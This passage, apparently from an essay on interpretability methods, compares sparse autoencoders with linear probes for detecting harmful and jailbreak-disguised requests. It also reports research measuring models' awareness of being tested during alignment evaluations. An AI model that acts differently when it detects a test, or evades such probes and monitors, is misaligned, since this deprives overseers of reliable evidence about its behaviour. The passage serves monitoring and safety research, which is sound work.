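A direction can be useful for monitoring if it detects a trait, even if steering with it doesn't produce that trait. In AxBench, difference in means was the best detector but one of the poorer steering methods. The alternatives for monitoring are other detectors, including a second model that reads the text, so prompting's better results at writing formal English don't show how well directions work for monitoring.

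SAEs have also been disappointing as detectors. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a classifier using only a few SAE features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new jailbreaks. Instead, an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and about 20 features could but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

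A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE discards some of the relevant information. This is a problem for steering too, because a developer can't turn up a feature that the SAE hasn't learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

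Smith and colleagues gave SAE research lower priority because of this result and other teams' failures in steering, probing and removing knowledge from models. They did not call SAEs useless, since they had found them helpful for tasks such as spotting flaws in a dataset. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that task with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

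*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a broader change of course at Google DeepMind, away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems where researchers can measure progress. The team recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and adding complexity only when these fail. It still values SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know their target, as they do with formality, the team advises them to build a dataset for it.

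The Sonnet 4.5 experiment divided the work this way. Anthropic used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one, and found that features for fake and fictional content were among those whose activation on its alignment tests had increased most. A prompt could not have replaced this step, because the researchers did not know in advance which features would change. A pair of short sentences was enough for the steering.

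*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to letting baselines decide what to study. It argues that interpretability research carries extra burdens and has to compete with methods that don't, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they explain anything. The objection has some force for research that aims at understanding, such as the search for shared features of slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. It is less convincing for a vector offered as a way to control what a model writes, since users will judge the vector by its output.

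Baselines are also hard to set for monitoring when nobody has correct labels. Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being tested with probes made from the three testing vectors, with a system that translates activations into written explanations, and by asking the model afterwards. All three methods distinguished tests from real use and gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios. But their readings correlated only weakly with one another, either because they measured different kinds of awareness or because some were inaccurate. A formality probe is much easier to check, because people can read the emails it flags.
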